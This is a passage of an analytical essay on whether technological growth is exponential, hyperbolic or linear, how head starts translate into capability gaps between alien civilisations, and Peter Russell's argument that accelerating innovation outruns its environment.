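Peter Russell's principle that innovation breeds innovation holds in every row except the first, since it is true for any φ above zero. It therefore gives no reason to expect the one value of φ that makes growth exponential under constant effort. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, makes a similar point about the microscope, which economists often cite as an invention that leads to further inventions. A microscope helps researchers find new molecules, which improve people's health. For growth to be exponential, the molecules would also have to help researchers build better microscopes, which would lead to better molecules, and so on.

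### The research behind Moore's law

Computer chips are the best candidate for such a loop. Moore's law, with a doubling roughly every two years, would suggest a φ of 1 if research effort had stayed constant. But *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, estimates, as Philippon reports it, that keeping up this pace takes about 18 times as many resources as in the 1970s. If φ were 1, 18 times the research should have made chips improve 18 times as fast, with a doubling every six weeks.

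The estimate implies that φ is about 0.8. Over forty years, a two-year doubling time gives 20 doublings of the transistor count, while an 18-fold increase in research is 4.2 doublings. A constant growth rate requires R to rise in proportion to A^(1−φ), so 1 − φ is 4.2/20, or about 0.2. Although φ is fairly close to 1, the extra research made a large difference. With research held at its 1970s level, the equation gives a roughly 700-fold improvement over the forty years, compared with a million-fold improvement at the two-year doubling time.

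The finding's main weakness is that it depends on what counts as a unit of progress. Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected in 2021 that Bloom and colleagues take exponential growth as their benchmark. Bloom and colleagues divide a constant percentage growth rate by a growing research effort, so research productivity has to fall. If one instead counts the transistors added each year, a given amount of research now achieves about 58,000 times more than it did in the 1970s, on the figures above. The two calculations are compatible because both results follow whenever φ lies between 0 and 1. Philippon also concludes that Moore's law is probably better than linear but worse than exponential.

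Other fields look less favorable. The Center for Global Development, a think tank, notes that the United States has 25 times as many crop researchers as it did in 1960, but corn yields have risen only linearly. Constant yearly gains from a growing research staff imply a φ below zero. The comparison is rough because crop researchers also work on other plants and on traits besides yield.

Kurzweil's derivation of double exponential growth depends heavily on the value of φ. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, he assumes that computing power is proportional to the knowledge of how to build computers, and that this knowledge grows at a rate proportional to computing power. Together, these assumptions set φ to 1 and give exponential growth. He then adds that the resources spent on computing also grow exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise exponentially. With a φ of 0.8,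 the same growth in resources would produce only ordinary exponential growth. Any φ above 1 would produce a singularity, as Kurzweil notes, but he finds this hard to believe because matter and energy appear to be finite.

He also gives a second derivation, in which a network effect adds a term W ln W to the growth of knowledge W. But he chooses this term because the data already look double exponential to him, so the derivation is not independent evidence that they are.

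### World product since the Stone Age

Technology as a whole can't be counted the way transistors can, so the usual proxy over long periods is gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), the economist Robin Hanson fitted growth curves to 54 estimates of gross world product, starting 2 million years ago. He took most of the estimates from the economic historian Brad De Long, who had inferred them from population figures, using a simple relation between population growth and income per head that seems to hold for poor societies. Hanson replaced the oldest figures with newer population estimates, partly based on genetic evidence.

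Hanson treats economic history as a sequence of "modes", each growing exponentially at its own constant rate. A new mode starts as a tiny part of the economy, grows faster than the rest and eventually dominates. His first model adds the modes together. His second, which he prefers, combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), which is the same as adding them when a is 1. The larger a is, the more abrupt the switch to the new mode. He found an abrupt switch to farming (a = 2.4) and a gradual one to industry (a = 0.094).

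| Mode | Doubling time, sum of four modes | Doubling time, preferred model |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

The average error is 1.8% for the sum and 1.7% for the preferred model. The best hyperbolic curve has an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. Hanson also includes the growth of animal brains as an even earlier mode. He bases this partly on Dale Russell's 1983 paper, from which he takes a doubling of relative brain size every 50 million years.

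The main weakness of these fits is their flexibility. Each has eight adjustable parameters, while a hyperbolic curve has two or three, so their smaller error is unsurprising. Hanson grants that the mode with the 58-year doubling time seems only to smooth the transition around it. The two models also fit the past about equally well, even though their doubling times for the industrial mode differ by more than a factor of two.

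Hanson tested both models by refitting them to the data up to 1900. The sum then forecast that world product would grow 35-fold over the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. His preferred model forecast only 22-fold growth, mainly because it put the transition to industry forty years too late. Both models have overestimated growth since then. World product doubled between 2000 and 2019, but the sum implies growth by a factor of about 2.4 and the preferred model about 2.7.

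This record makes it hard to put much trust in Hanson's best-known extrapolation. His preferred model gives a further growth mode a doubling time of one to three weeks if it speeds up growth by as much as earlier modes did. He makes this conditional on another transition being possible.

Where Hanson sees several laws in succession, Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fits a single law to the whole period since 10,000 BC. Leaving out its random part, it is

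dy/dt = sy^(1+B)

where y is gross world product and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero and hyperbolic if B is positive. Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had applied this equation to world population in 1960, and calculated that the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026.

David Roodman's main addition is a random shock at every moment, whose effects carry over into later growth. His model treats the historical record as one of many histories that could have happened, including some in which an epidemic delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years. This lets him estimate B with a proper margin of error, and he gets 0.55 with a standard error of 0.05. At that value, each doubling of world product raises the growth rate by about 46%. The median date at which his model reaches infinity is 2047, and the probability that it never does is about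 10^(−69).

Roodman plots his data on a logarithmic time axis counted back from 2050, much like Dale Russell's. But Roodman's estimate does not have the same problem, because his equation relates growth to the size of the economy, not to the number of years before a chosen date.

Most of the observations fall between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. Roodman considers this a good fit, but only about a fifth of the observations would fall there if the model had the right amount of randomness. The model seems to predict larger fluctuations than the series contains, possibly because the early estimates are too smooth.

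Recent growth is a bigger problem for Roodman's curve. Ignoring the random shocks, the time left until infinity is 1/(Bg), where g is the current growth rate. Reaching infinity 28 years after 2019 would require growth of about 6.5% a year in 2019. The economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is an average of 3.7% a year, so it had already fallen well behind the curve when Roodman published it. He does not take the infinity literally, but he thinks it suggests that the world economy is less stable than the last two centuries make it look, and that it could either grow enormously or collapse, for instance by destroying a natural resource it depends on.

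### Why the acceleration stopped

World product first grew by more than 0.03% a year around 5000 BC, by more than 0.3% around 1400, and by more than 3% shortly after 1900. But income per head in the most advanced economies has grown steadily at roughly 2% a year for about 150 years. Davidson's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021) explains both patterns with one feedback loop. Davidson wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where Roodman also worked, and used Roodman's data, so his report and Roodman's work are not independent evidence of acceleration.

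Tom Davidson argues that for most of history, better ideas raised output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. In the idea-production equation, R therefore grows with A. If R is proportional to A, the total power of A on the right-hand side is φ + 1, so growth is hyperbolic for any φ above zero. Growth can therefore accelerate even if ideas get harder to find, as long as the number of people looking for them rises fast enough. Roodman makes a similar point about Bloom and colleagues, whose finding at first seems to contradict his own.

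The loop broke around 1880, when families in richer countries had fewer children as their incomes rose, so output no longer determined population size. Since then, a growing number of researchers have worked against diminishing returns, which is the case of φ below 1. Davidson notes that the number of researchers has grown exponentially over the last 80 years, while income per head has grown only at a constant rate. He thinks that AI systems able to do research could close the loop again.

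This is the most convincing account of the long record, though it relies on very uncertain data for early periods. It also suggests that recent exponential growth may not last. Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. The number of researchers can keep growing faster than the population only while their share of it rises, and that share cannot exceed 100%. If their number eventually stops growing and φ is below 1, technology will keep improving but its percentage growth rate will fall towards zero.

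### Linear productivity

Philippon, an economist at New York University, thinks productivity was not growing exponentially in the first place. He studies total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labor and capital do not explain, which economists commonly use to measure technology. He finds that it grows by a constant amount rather than by the constant percentage that textbooks assume.

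He starts with productivity in the United States after 1947. He fits an exponential and a straight line to the years up to 1983. Both fit about equally well, so he compares their forecasts for 1984 to 2019. The straight line comes much closer to what happened, while the exponential overshoots. With the 1947 level set to 1, productivity rises by about 0.0245 every year. That is 2.45% growth at the beginning but only half as much about forty years later, when productivity has doubled. Linear growth would then account for the much-discussed slowdown in American productivity growth, because the same yearly gain is a shrinking percentage of a rising level.

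Philippon repeats the comparison for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019, updating the estimated trend each year and forecasting ten years ahead. The straight line does better in every country, even Taiwan, whose productivity index rose from 0.2 in 1955 to 1 in 2017. Overall, the exponential model's errors are 30% to 60% larger. This is strong evidence against using a constant percentage growth rate to forecast productivity over a few decades.

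In Philippon's model, productivity grows by a constant amount each year, but income per head grows by a larger amount each year because better technology also makes it worthwhile to invest in more capital. The percentage growth rate of income per head still falls towards zero.

In the idea-production equation, a straight line means a φ of 0 if research effort is constant, and a negative φ if effort grows. Philippon uses a thought experiment to argue that past ideas have only a weak influence. Suppose the US productivity boom of the 1930s, when factories adopted electricity on a large scale, had come twenty years earlier. Under the exponential model, output today would be about twice as high, which he finds implausible. Under the linear model, it would be about 15% higher.

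The argument works against a φ of exactly 1, where a head start lasts forever as a constant percentage, but not against exponential growth in general. With a φ of 0.8 and a growing number of researchers, growth is still exponential, but the percentage advantage from an early boom fades.

Philippon's result also depends on the measure. A quantity that grows exponentially still does so when squared or square-rooted, but one that grows linearly does not stay linear. Economists can define technology so that it improves labor alone, which amounts to raising Philippon's measure to a power of about 1.4 and makes its growth faster than linear. Removing the effect of better education instead makes growth slower than linear. Philippon cites a paper by Guzey and co-authors in support, but its title includes the claim that total factor productivity should never be used as a measure of innovation.

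Research can produce exponentially more ideas while productivity rises only linearly. Philippon mentions an explanation by the economist Charles Jones, which assumes that researchers draw ideas at random, that the quality of ideas follows an exponential distribution, and that only the best idea matters. The best of n draws then has a quality of about ln n, in suitable units. If the number of draws doubles every twenty years, the best idea improves by the same amount every twenty years. The number of ideas, or of transistors on a chip, can therefore grow exponentially while what people gain from them does not.

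Over longer periods, a single straight line does not fit the data. Philippon finds breaks around 1650 and 1830 in British data and around 1930 in American data. After each break, the yearly increase in productivity is larger than before. He links the later breaks to general-purpose technologies such as electric power, which improve many other technologies. He suggests that a new break has a constant probability of 0.5% to 1% a year.

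In *Is growth linear, not exponential?* (The Roots of Progress), Jason Crawford finds the evidence for linear growth in the twentieth century compelling but criticises Philippon's treatment of the breaks. If very long-run growth is faster than exponential, breaks should become larger and more frequent, but a constant probability would leave them equally frequent. Philippon does not explain their size either. The objection is serious for Peter Russell's question because nearly all of the long-run acceleration in Philippon's account comes from the breaks.

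### One S-curve after another

Crawford (2020) describes long-run growth as a series of logistic curves, one for each narrowly defined technology. Electric power grew rapidly from the 1880s and flattened once the whole country had it. Investment and talent then move to newer fields, and growth continues over centuries because new curves keep adding to the old ones.

Peter Russell relies on the same idea when he expects the acceleration to move from exhausted areas into new ones. In *Waking Up in Time*, he describes it as having moved through biological evolution, farming, industry and information technology, and suggests that the development of human consciousness may come next.

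A series of S-curves can certainly add up to an exponential, but only under two conditions. Each ceiling must be higher than the last by a constant factor, and the curves must arrive at regular intervals. If the factor is q and the interval is T years, the ceilings double every T × ln 2/ln q years. Ceilings that rise tenfold every 20 years, for example, double about every 6 years. (For the total to look smooth, each curve must also take roughly as long to rise as the next one takes to arrive. If it rises much faster, the result is a staircase.)

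In every row of the table below, the ceiling rises from 1 to 10 in the first 20 years.

| Each new ceiling | Intervals in years | Ceiling in year 100 | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the last | 20, 20, 20 … | 100,000 | exponential |
| 9 more than the last | 20, 20, 20 … | 46 | linear |
| 10 times the last | 20, 40, 80 … | 100 | a power of time |
| 10 times the last | 20, 10, 5 … | infinite by year 40 | hyperbolic |

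The first S-curve looks the same in all four cases, so we can't infer the growth law from the existence of successors. Peter Russell's phases in *A Singularity in Time* also get shorter and shorter, and they correspond to the last row if the ceilings keep rising by a constant factor. His argument that progress as a whole escapes the limits of each technology therefore requires the succession to keep speeding up, and the fact that earlier technologies found successors cannot guarantee that.

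The conditions also require a common scale. Without a unit that covers both, nobody can say whether the ceiling of antibiotics is ten times higher than the steam engine's. World product and productivity are the obvious choices, but neither meets the two conditions.

Hanson's growth modes have no ceilings, but one can still compare how much growth each contributed and how long it lasted. In his preferred model, hunting accounts for 8.9 doublings of world product and farming for 7.6, which are increases of the same order (about 480-fold and 190-fold). But hunting dominated for about 2 million years and farming for about 7,000. The interval shrank almost 300-fold, which is much closer to the last row of the table than to the first.

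Philippon's breaks are more evenly spaced. The first two periods lasted about 180 and 100 years, and the third had lasted almost 90 when his data ended in 2019. If breaks kept coming at such intervals, and each raised the yearly gain to the same percentage of current productivity, the straight lines between breaks would together follow an exponential. But the percentage rose from 0.35% after 1650 to 0.82% after 1830 and 3.26% after 1930, so growth across the breaks was faster than exponential. Within each period, growth was linear and therefore slower than exponential. None of the breaks corresponds to computers. The Roots of Progress raises the possibility that their break is still to come, since electricity affected productivity decades after its invention.

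## How a difference in age becomes a difference in capability

Steps 3 and 4 compare civilisations that began at different times, and the comparison is simplest if both grow exponentially. Suppose they start from the same level, N₀, and share a doubling time of T years, but one starts D years before the other. When the younger civilisation has been growing for t years, it has reached N₀ × 2^(t/T), and the older one has reached N₀ × 2^((t+D)/T). Dividing the older level by the younger gives the capability gap:

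G = 2^(D/T)

N₀ and t both cancel, so the gap is constant and depends only on how many doubling times fit into the head start.

| Head start | Gap at 1% a year | Gap at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 years | 2.7 | 7.2 |
| 1,000 years | 21,000 | 400 million |
| 10,000 years | 10^43 | 10^86 |
| 1,000,000 years | 10^4,321 | 10^8,600 |

A difference in starting capability matters less than one might expect. At 2% annual growth, starting ten times as capable is equivalent to starting 116 years earlier, and starting a thousand times as capable to starting about 350 years earlier.

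The last row cannot describe anything real, since it contains numbers with thousands of digits. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, works out how soon such growth becomes impossible. After 8,200 years at 2%, the world economy would be 3 × 10^70 times its present size. The Galaxy contains at most about 5 × 10^69 atoms, so each atom would have to support several economies as large as today's. Nobody could bring in matter from outside the Galaxy in that time, because it is more than 100,000 light-years across.

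In a follow-up on his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky asks what continued growth would mean if wealth does not have to consist of matter. Another 1,200 years of 2% growth would multiply the economy by 20 billion, so for every atom in the Galaxy, someone would need to have a year 20 billion times better than a perfect one. It is hard to say what such a year would consist of, though he does not claim that it is inconceivable.

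Hanson has made the same argument with other growth rates. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* quotes his calculation that doubling every 15 years would multiply the economy by 10^200 in 10,000 years. Business Insider's *Futurist economist predicts permanent slowdown within one million years* quotes an example with slower growth from his book *The Age of Em*, a factor of 10^3,000 in a million years, which is only about 0.7% a year but still far too much.

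A limit of one present-day economy per atom allows about 230 doublings, which would take some 8,000 years at 2% annual growth. A limit a trillion times higher would add only 1,400 years, so the exact limit hardly matters. Step 2 can therefore hold for many doublings but not over cosmic time.

### How far apart in age

Differences in age between Earth-like planets can reach billions of years. *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI*, by Ćirković and Bradbury, cites calculations by Lineweaver and others that such planets began forming more than 9 billion years ago and have a median age of 6.4 ± 0.7 billion years. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so the median planet is nearly 2 billion years older.

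The historian of science Dick (2003), in *Bringing Culture to Cosmos*, allows five billion years for intelligence to evolve and concludes that the first civilisations in the Galaxy could have appeared 4 to 5 billion years ago. Tipler (2007), in *Intelligent Life in Cosmology*, likewise expects most intelligent species to be billions of years older than humanity. He complains that most people, including most scientists, tacitly give every alien civilisation the technology of the late 20th century. (Tipler's own conclusion is that such species would have reached us by now, so they do not exist in our part of the universe.)

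A civilisation on an older planet loses its head start if it dies young. *Contact Inequality* (Kipping, Frank and Scharf, 2020) models this with a constant risk of dying out, which produces many short-lived civilisations and a few long-lived ones. The long-lived ones are still overrepresented among those alive at any given moment. If half of all civilisations last 100 years and half last 9,900, then 99% of those alive at a random date are long-lived.

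Since nobody knows the average lifetime of civilisations, Kipping and colleagues consider all values up to a maximum. They find that a civilisation we detect is probably older than ours if this maximum exceeds about 2.7 times humanity's age as a detectable civilisation. Their main example sets the maximum at 9.43 times humanity's age, which makes our age the median for all civilisations. Their formulas give a 74% chance that the civilisation we detect is older than ours, and an average age 4.7 times ours. If humanity has been detectable for a century, the average lead is 370 years. With capability growing 2% a year, a lead of that length would make the other civilisation about 1,500 times as capable as ours.

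This result is useful because it doesn't require any civilisation to survive for a million years, but we can learn little from it about how old civilisations really are. When the maximum age is large, the average is about a third of it, so a model predicts billion-year-old neighbours because someone set the maximum high enough to include them. Kipping and colleagues also warn that age does not guarantee better technology.

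### With a ceiling

If growth has to stop within thousands of years while ages differ by billions, most civilisations will have stopped growing long ago. If every civilisation grows for 10,000 years and then stays at the same ceiling, and ages are spread evenly over a billion years, only one civilisation in 100,000 is still growing. (Growth would have to average less than 2% a year, since 10,000 years at 2% is already more than the atoms in the Galaxy could support.) The table shows what to expect among 10 billion randomly chosen pairs.

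| Pair | Number of pairs | Capability gap |
|---|---|---|
| Both at the ceiling | 9,999,800,001 | none |
| One at the ceiling, one still growing | 199,998 | usually enormous |
| Both still growing | 1 | usually large |

Almost every pair of civilisations is equally matched because both are at the ceiling, which contradicts step 4. Step 4 does hold between humanity and an old civilisation, because humanity is still growing while 99,999 of every 100,000 other civilisations are at the ceiling. At 2% growth, a civilisation within a factor of two of our capability has to be within 35 years of our age, and only about one in 14 million would be.

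The gap between humanity and the other civilisation now depends on the height of the ceiling rather than on that civilisation's age. If the ceiling is the energy output of a star like the Sun, the gap is the 45 doublings calculated earlier, a factor of about 4 × 10^13, whether the other civilisation is a million years old or a billion.

The ceiling may also be much lower. *A Less Terrifying Universe?* (Corbet, 2025) proposes that technology will level off with no further advance comparable to harnessing electricity, and far below the ability to use a star's whole output. If civilisations last much longer than humanity has had advanced technology, essentially all of them would be at this plateau. They might be well ahead of us but still comprehensible, and Corbet suggests that contact could leave us slightly disappointed.

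His evidence for a low plateau is thin. He points to signs that patents and scientific papers are becoming less disruptive, to the slowing of Moore's law, and to energy use per person in the United States, which has fallen since 1979. A slowdown in some kinds of growth in one civilisation over a few decades does not show how far technology can go, and falling energy use may only mean that people use energy more efficiently.

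Corbet has a stronger case for expecting every civilisation to face the same ceiling. If the ceiling comes from the laws of nature, it applies whatever a civilisation's biology. Civilisations that choose to stop earlier would be an exception, and the gap between them and the rest would be permanent.

### Different growth rates

Two civilisations that grow at different rates move apart even if they start on the same day, so step 4 no longer depends on step 3. If one grows at 2% a year and the other at 3%, the ratio between them is 2.7 after a century and about 17,000 after a thousand years. The ratio doubles every 71 years.

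A fast late starter can also overtake a slow early one. If the older civilisation grows at rate r₁ and has a head start of D years, a younger one growing at rate r₂ catches up after

r₁D/(r₂ − r₁)

years. A lead of 1,000 years at 2% lasts for about 2,000 years against a rival growing at 3%. A lead of a million years would last for two million, by which time both would have reached any ceiling. A ceiling makes growth rates matter much less. The 45 doublings take 1,600 years at 2% and about 1,050 years at 3%, and neither figure is significant next to a billion years.

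Very slow growth is a more serious complication. A civilisation that needs more than a million years for 45 doublings has a doubling time above 22,000 years. Hanson estimates that the human economy grew ten times more slowly than that in its hunting period. A species could make tools for millions of years and remain behind a newcomer that industrialised a few centuries ago. The gap formula should therefore use the time since fast growth began, and the age of a planet or a species is a poor guide to that.

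### Older minds and first contact

Researchers in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) have used the argument mainly to predict what kind of beings we would meet, and Dick thinks they would be machines. He expects a technological civilisation to be biological for its first century or so, to combine biology and machines for up to a thousand years, and then to become "postbiological", with artificial intelligence as the dominant form. If civilisations last a billion years and the biological phase lasts a thousand, only one civilisation in a million is biological.

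This is the same calculation as the one with the ceiling, and it depends just as heavily on survival. If civilisations last 10,000 years, one in ten is biological. Any kind of progress that produces capable machines within a thousand years is enough, whether or not it is exponential. Dick expects such progress because of what he calls the Intelligence Principle, the idea that a society will improve intelligence whenever it can or else risk being displaced. He admits there is no accepted theory of cultural evolution, even for Earth, and he relies partly on forecasts by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. The principle is a plausible guess about competitive societies, but a society without rivals might not face that pressure.

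Dick concludes that if civilisations are long-lived, there may be many for SETI to find, but their minds may differ too much from ours for communication. Short-lived civilisations may be easier to understand but too scarce to find.

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, give two reasons to expect any extraterrestrials we meet to be stronger than us. Humanity has had radio for only about a century, so a civilisation that exists at the same time as ours has probably had advanced technology for longer. Even a younger civilisation would have to be ahead of us to make contact, because humanity has not yet mastered interstellar communication or travel. They infer that the outcome would depend mostly on what the extraterrestrials wanted, and that humanity would almost certainly lose a fight.

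The point about younger civilisations is sound and needs no assumption about growth rates. It applies to visitors and to senders of powerful signals, but not to a civilisation that we merely overhear. Corbet notes that the Square Kilometre Array, a radio telescope under construction, might detect a copy of the Earth up to about 650 light-years away, and its inhabitants would be no more capable than we are.

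### Garrett's detection window

In July 2026, the radio astronomer Garrett (2026), in *SETI's blind spot*, used exponential growth to argue that the most advanced civilisations are the ones we are least likely to notice. He calls a civilisation's technological level K and lets it grow exponentially at a rate α. Our instruments can detect technology only between two levels. Below K_min its traces are too faint, and above K_max it relies on principles or media that we do not know how to observe. The time a civilisation spends between these levels is

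τ = (1/α) ln(K_max/K_min)

This is the gap formula solved for time. Garrett assumes that K_max is a million times K_min. That is about 20 doublings, so a civilisation remains detectable for about 20 doubling times.

The table gives Garrett's four cases. Its last column uses a rule of thumb from the longer first version of the paper, *Blink and you'll miss it* (2025). *Blink and you'll miss it* replaces a civilisation's lifetime in the Drake equation with the detection window. With optimistic values for the other terms, this gives about one detectable civilisation in the Galaxy for every 100 years of the window.

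| Growth | Doubling time | Detection window | Detectable civilisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-industrial | 100 years | 2,000 years | 20 |
| Late 20th century | 25 years | 500 years | 5 |
| Early AI era | 5 years | 100 years | 1 |
| Driven by superintelligence | 1 year or less | 20 years or less | 0.2 or fewer |

Garrett concludes that the absence of detected signals may reflect how short this phase is rather than a lack of civilisations. He adds that searches are more likely to find civilisations whose technology grows slowly. If half of all civilisations double their technology every 100 years and half do so every year, 99% of those in this phase at any moment are the slower kind.

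The million-fold range is a guess, but the result is not very sensitive to it. A range of 10^15 would make the windows only two and a half times as long. The doubling times matter much more, and the evidence for them is weak. Garrett takes 100 and 25 years from the inventor Buckminster Fuller's estimates of how fast human knowledge was doubling around 1900 and 1950. The 5-year figure is his own judgment of the average for all technology, and he cites Moore's law and the doubling of AI models' capability within about a year.

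The shortest windows depend on Garrett's assumption that AI raises α. He calls AI a "meta-technology" that speeds up innovation in every field, including AI itself. The model does not derive this effect and represents AI only as a larger value of α. Rapid progress in AI does not by itself show that rockets or power stations will improve at the same pace. The assumption is less demanding than it looks in one respect, because the faster growth has to last for only 20 doublings.

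The upper limit, K_max, is a greater difficulty because Garrett and Corbet disagree on whether civilisations ever reach it. If technology levels off below K_max, as Corbet's plateau would imply, a civilisation that enters the window stays there for the rest of its life, and rapid growth only gets it there sooner.

More advanced technology also may not be harder to see. Garrett's best example of technology becoming less visible is the Earth's radio emission. From about 1930 to 1990 it came mainly from a few powerful transmitters on narrow frequency bands, the kind of signal that most searches look for. Since then it has come mainly from many weak digital devices that spread their signals over wide bands. But Kipping and colleagues list many other traces that humanity may leave in future, including space mining and ever-growing energy use, and they think disappearing would take deliberate effort.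 Garrett also recommends looking for waste heat from giant structures, which could remain visible for millions of years. His window seems to be a better measure of how long one kind of signal lasts than of how long a civilisation remains detectable.

Kipping and colleagues expect any civilisation we meet to be older than ours, because long-lived civilisations have more time to be noticed. They grant that the prediction would reverse if civilisations became harder to detect quickly enough as they aged. In Garrett's model, a civilisation that lasts a billion years is visible for no longer than one that lasts a thousand, so a longer life doesn't make it more likely to be noticed.

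### Resources and capability

All these calculations treat a civilisation's capability as proportional to a proxy such as energy or computing power, but what it can do with those resources may not grow in proportion to them.

Suppose capability rises with the logarithm of resources, so that each doubling of resources adds one unit of capability. If resources grow exponentially, doubling every T years, then capability grows linearly, and a head start of D years produces a constant difference of D/T units. The table shows three possible relationships between resources and capability, with resources growing at 2% a year.

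| Capability rises with | Gap after a head start of 100 years | Gap after a head start of 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 7.2 times | 400 million times |
| Square root of resources | 2.7 times | 20,000 times |
| Logarithm of resources | 2.9 units | 29 units |

With a square root, the older civilisation is still ahead by a huge ratio, but with a logarithm the ratio shrinks as both civilisations advance. The older one has twice as much capability when the younger has 29 units, but only 14% more when the younger has 200.

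No single relationship holds for everything a civilisation does. Ćirković and Bradbury cite a physical limit on computing, under which the most information a computer can process is proportional to the energy it uses and inversely proportional to its temperature. At a given temperature, a thousand times the energy allows up to a thousand times the computation. But the benefit from that computation may grow much more slowly. In a game with 30 possible moves each turn, a program that examines every line of play needs 30 times as much computation to look one move further ahead. With 400 million times the computation, it can look just under six moves further.

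Some abilities have a fixed limit, no matter how many resources a civilisation has. One example is the top speed of spacecraft, which Corbet mentions as a possible measure of technology. The fastest human probe has reached 0.064% of the speed of light, so under known physics no civilisation's ships can be more than about 1,600 times faster.

The Kardashev scale, the usual ranking of civilisations, is also logarithmic. It classifies them by the power they use, and Corbet gives its three types as 10^23, 10^33 and 10^43 ergs per second, roughly the power of a planet, a star and a galaxy. Humanity is at about 0.72. A lead of 1,000 years at 2% growth multiplies power by 400 million, which is only 0.86 of a type on this scale. The logarithmic scale is a convention, so the small number is not evidence of how much or how little the extra power can achieve.

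A modest difference in capability can still decide a contest. The game-playing program that looks six moves further ahead would beat its rival almost every time. Baum and colleagues' warning about a fight could therefore be right even if capability rises only with the logarithm of resources. The same advantage might hardly matter when civilisations talk or trade.

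## Whether intelligence outruns its environment

Whether steps 5 and 6 hold depends on what "outrun" means, and writers on the subject use the idea in at least four ways.

### Four meanings of "outrun"

Intelligence outrunning its environment most commonly means that its demand for resources exceeds the supply. In *The Sustainability Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, Haqq-Misra and Baum (2009) call development sustainable only if resource consumption grows no faster than resource production. The Earth has a finite mass and receives sunlight at a constant rate, so they conclude that its production is at most constant and that consumption cannot grow exponentially forever. Their condition is slightly too weak, because the level of consumption matters as well as its growth. People who cut timber twice as fast as it grows back will run out of trees even if they never increase the yearly cut.

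Change can also come faster than bodies, institutions or ecosystems adapt to it, even when nothing is scarce. In *The intelligence paradox; will ET get the metabolic syndrome?*, Nunn, Guy and Bell (2014) propose that the pandemic of obesity and diabetes is an inevitable result of the evolution of intelligence. Bodies need mild stresses such as exercise to stay healthy (an effect called hormesis), and an intelligent species eventually develops technology that removes them. The harm comes from abundance, so more resources would not help. "Inevitable" seems too strong, though, since obesity is several times as common in the United States as in Japan, which is also rich and technologically advanced.

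Outrunning an environment can also mean escaping its limits, as Dale Russell thought large-brained animals did when they moved from the land into the sea. Technology extends this ability. *Exponential Expansion*, a paper on whether humanity is destined to spread through the Galaxy, dates the use of technology to exploit new situations to some 5 million years ago, when apes left the tropical forest for the savannas of East Africa. Russell thought that self-sustaining colonies in space might come next, and that the survival of life from Earth would then no longer depend on the Sun. In the logistic equation, escaping a limit raises the ceiling K, whereas a shortage means that N has reached it.

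The remaining meaning, from Dale Russell's 1983 paper, compares only rates of change. Russell wrote that the physical universe changes more slowly as time passes since the Big Bang, while biological complexity may change fastest at late times. He thought this made early and late times symmetrically important. Part of the symmetry probably comes from how he measured time. A quantity that grows as t^m, where t is the time since the Big Bang, has a percentage growth rate of m/t, which falls as t increases. His curve for brains has a rate of m/τ, where τ is the time remaining until the present, so that rate rises as the present approaches.

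Even if the contrast is real, it does not imply a conflict. A slowly changing universe is a stable place to live, and it becomes a problem only for a civilisation that needs more from it every year.

### Peter Russell's stress argument

Peter Russell's case rests on both shortages and failures to adapt, and he often moves between the two. He gives a long version of it in an essay from around the end of 2016. *Blind Spot* starts from the claim that nobody can stop innovation. Any intelligent species that uses tools will try to improve its life, and each improvement will make further ones easier. *The Evolutionary Explosion* traces humanity's break with the natural order to the first people who killed an animal by throwing a rock at it, and Russell thinks any such species would eventually have done the same.

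He considers several ways out and rejects them all. New technology might need fewer materials, advanced artificial intelligence might solve many of our problems, or a shift in consciousness might give people better values, but he thinks each would only redirect innovation. Even if a few people survived a collapse, perhaps in the newly green polar regions, their descendants would slowly restart the process.

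Peter Russell argues that acceleration strains every system it touches. He defines stress as a failure to adapt to change. People work longer hours and burn out, economies come to depend on constant growth, and ecosystems receive pollutants faster than they can break them down. Solutions often create larger problems. Fossil fuels, for example, relieved an energy shortage and then changed the climate. The problems also interact, so people cannot solve them separately. Russell compares civilisation to a wheel that spins faster and faster until it breaks apart.

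From this he concludes that technological civilisations are short-lived. He applies the conclusion to every planet because the cause is acceleration itself, which even a wiser species could not avoid. He also uses it to answer the Fermi question, arguing that we see no other civilisations because each lasts only briefly on a cosmic timescale. He makes an exception for intelligent animals without hands, such as dolphins, and suggests that minds far greater than ours may have evolved in extraterrestrial oceans. In his view, then, intelligence outruns its environment when it produces technology, but need not otherwise.

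Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He says in one passage of *Blind Spot* that people burn fossil fuels thousands of times faster than the planet can reabsorb the carbon dioxide, and in another that they burn them hundreds of times faster. Plants and oceans absorb about half of what people emit, so the ratio is about two. This is still enough to warm the planet, but it is a much smaller mismatch, which a society could close by cutting its emissions.

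A more basic problem is that the argument needs two rates of change and Peter Russell gives evidence for only one. Suppose the pace of change grows at rate g, the pace that people and institutions can handle grows at rate h, and the second pace is now M times the first. Change then overtakes adaptation after

ln(M)/(g − h)

years. If people can handle twice the present pace, and the two rates are 2% and 1%, this takes 69 years. If the rates are 2% and 1.9%, it takes almost 700 years, and if h is at least as large as g, it never happens. Peter Russell writes as if the ability to adapt were more or less fixed. But if innovation breeds innovation, it should also produce better ways to adapt. Researchers developed vaccines against Covid-19 in under a year, for instance, when most earlier vaccines had taken many years. Human bodies and forests are harder to speed up, so his argument works best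 for them and worst for institutions.

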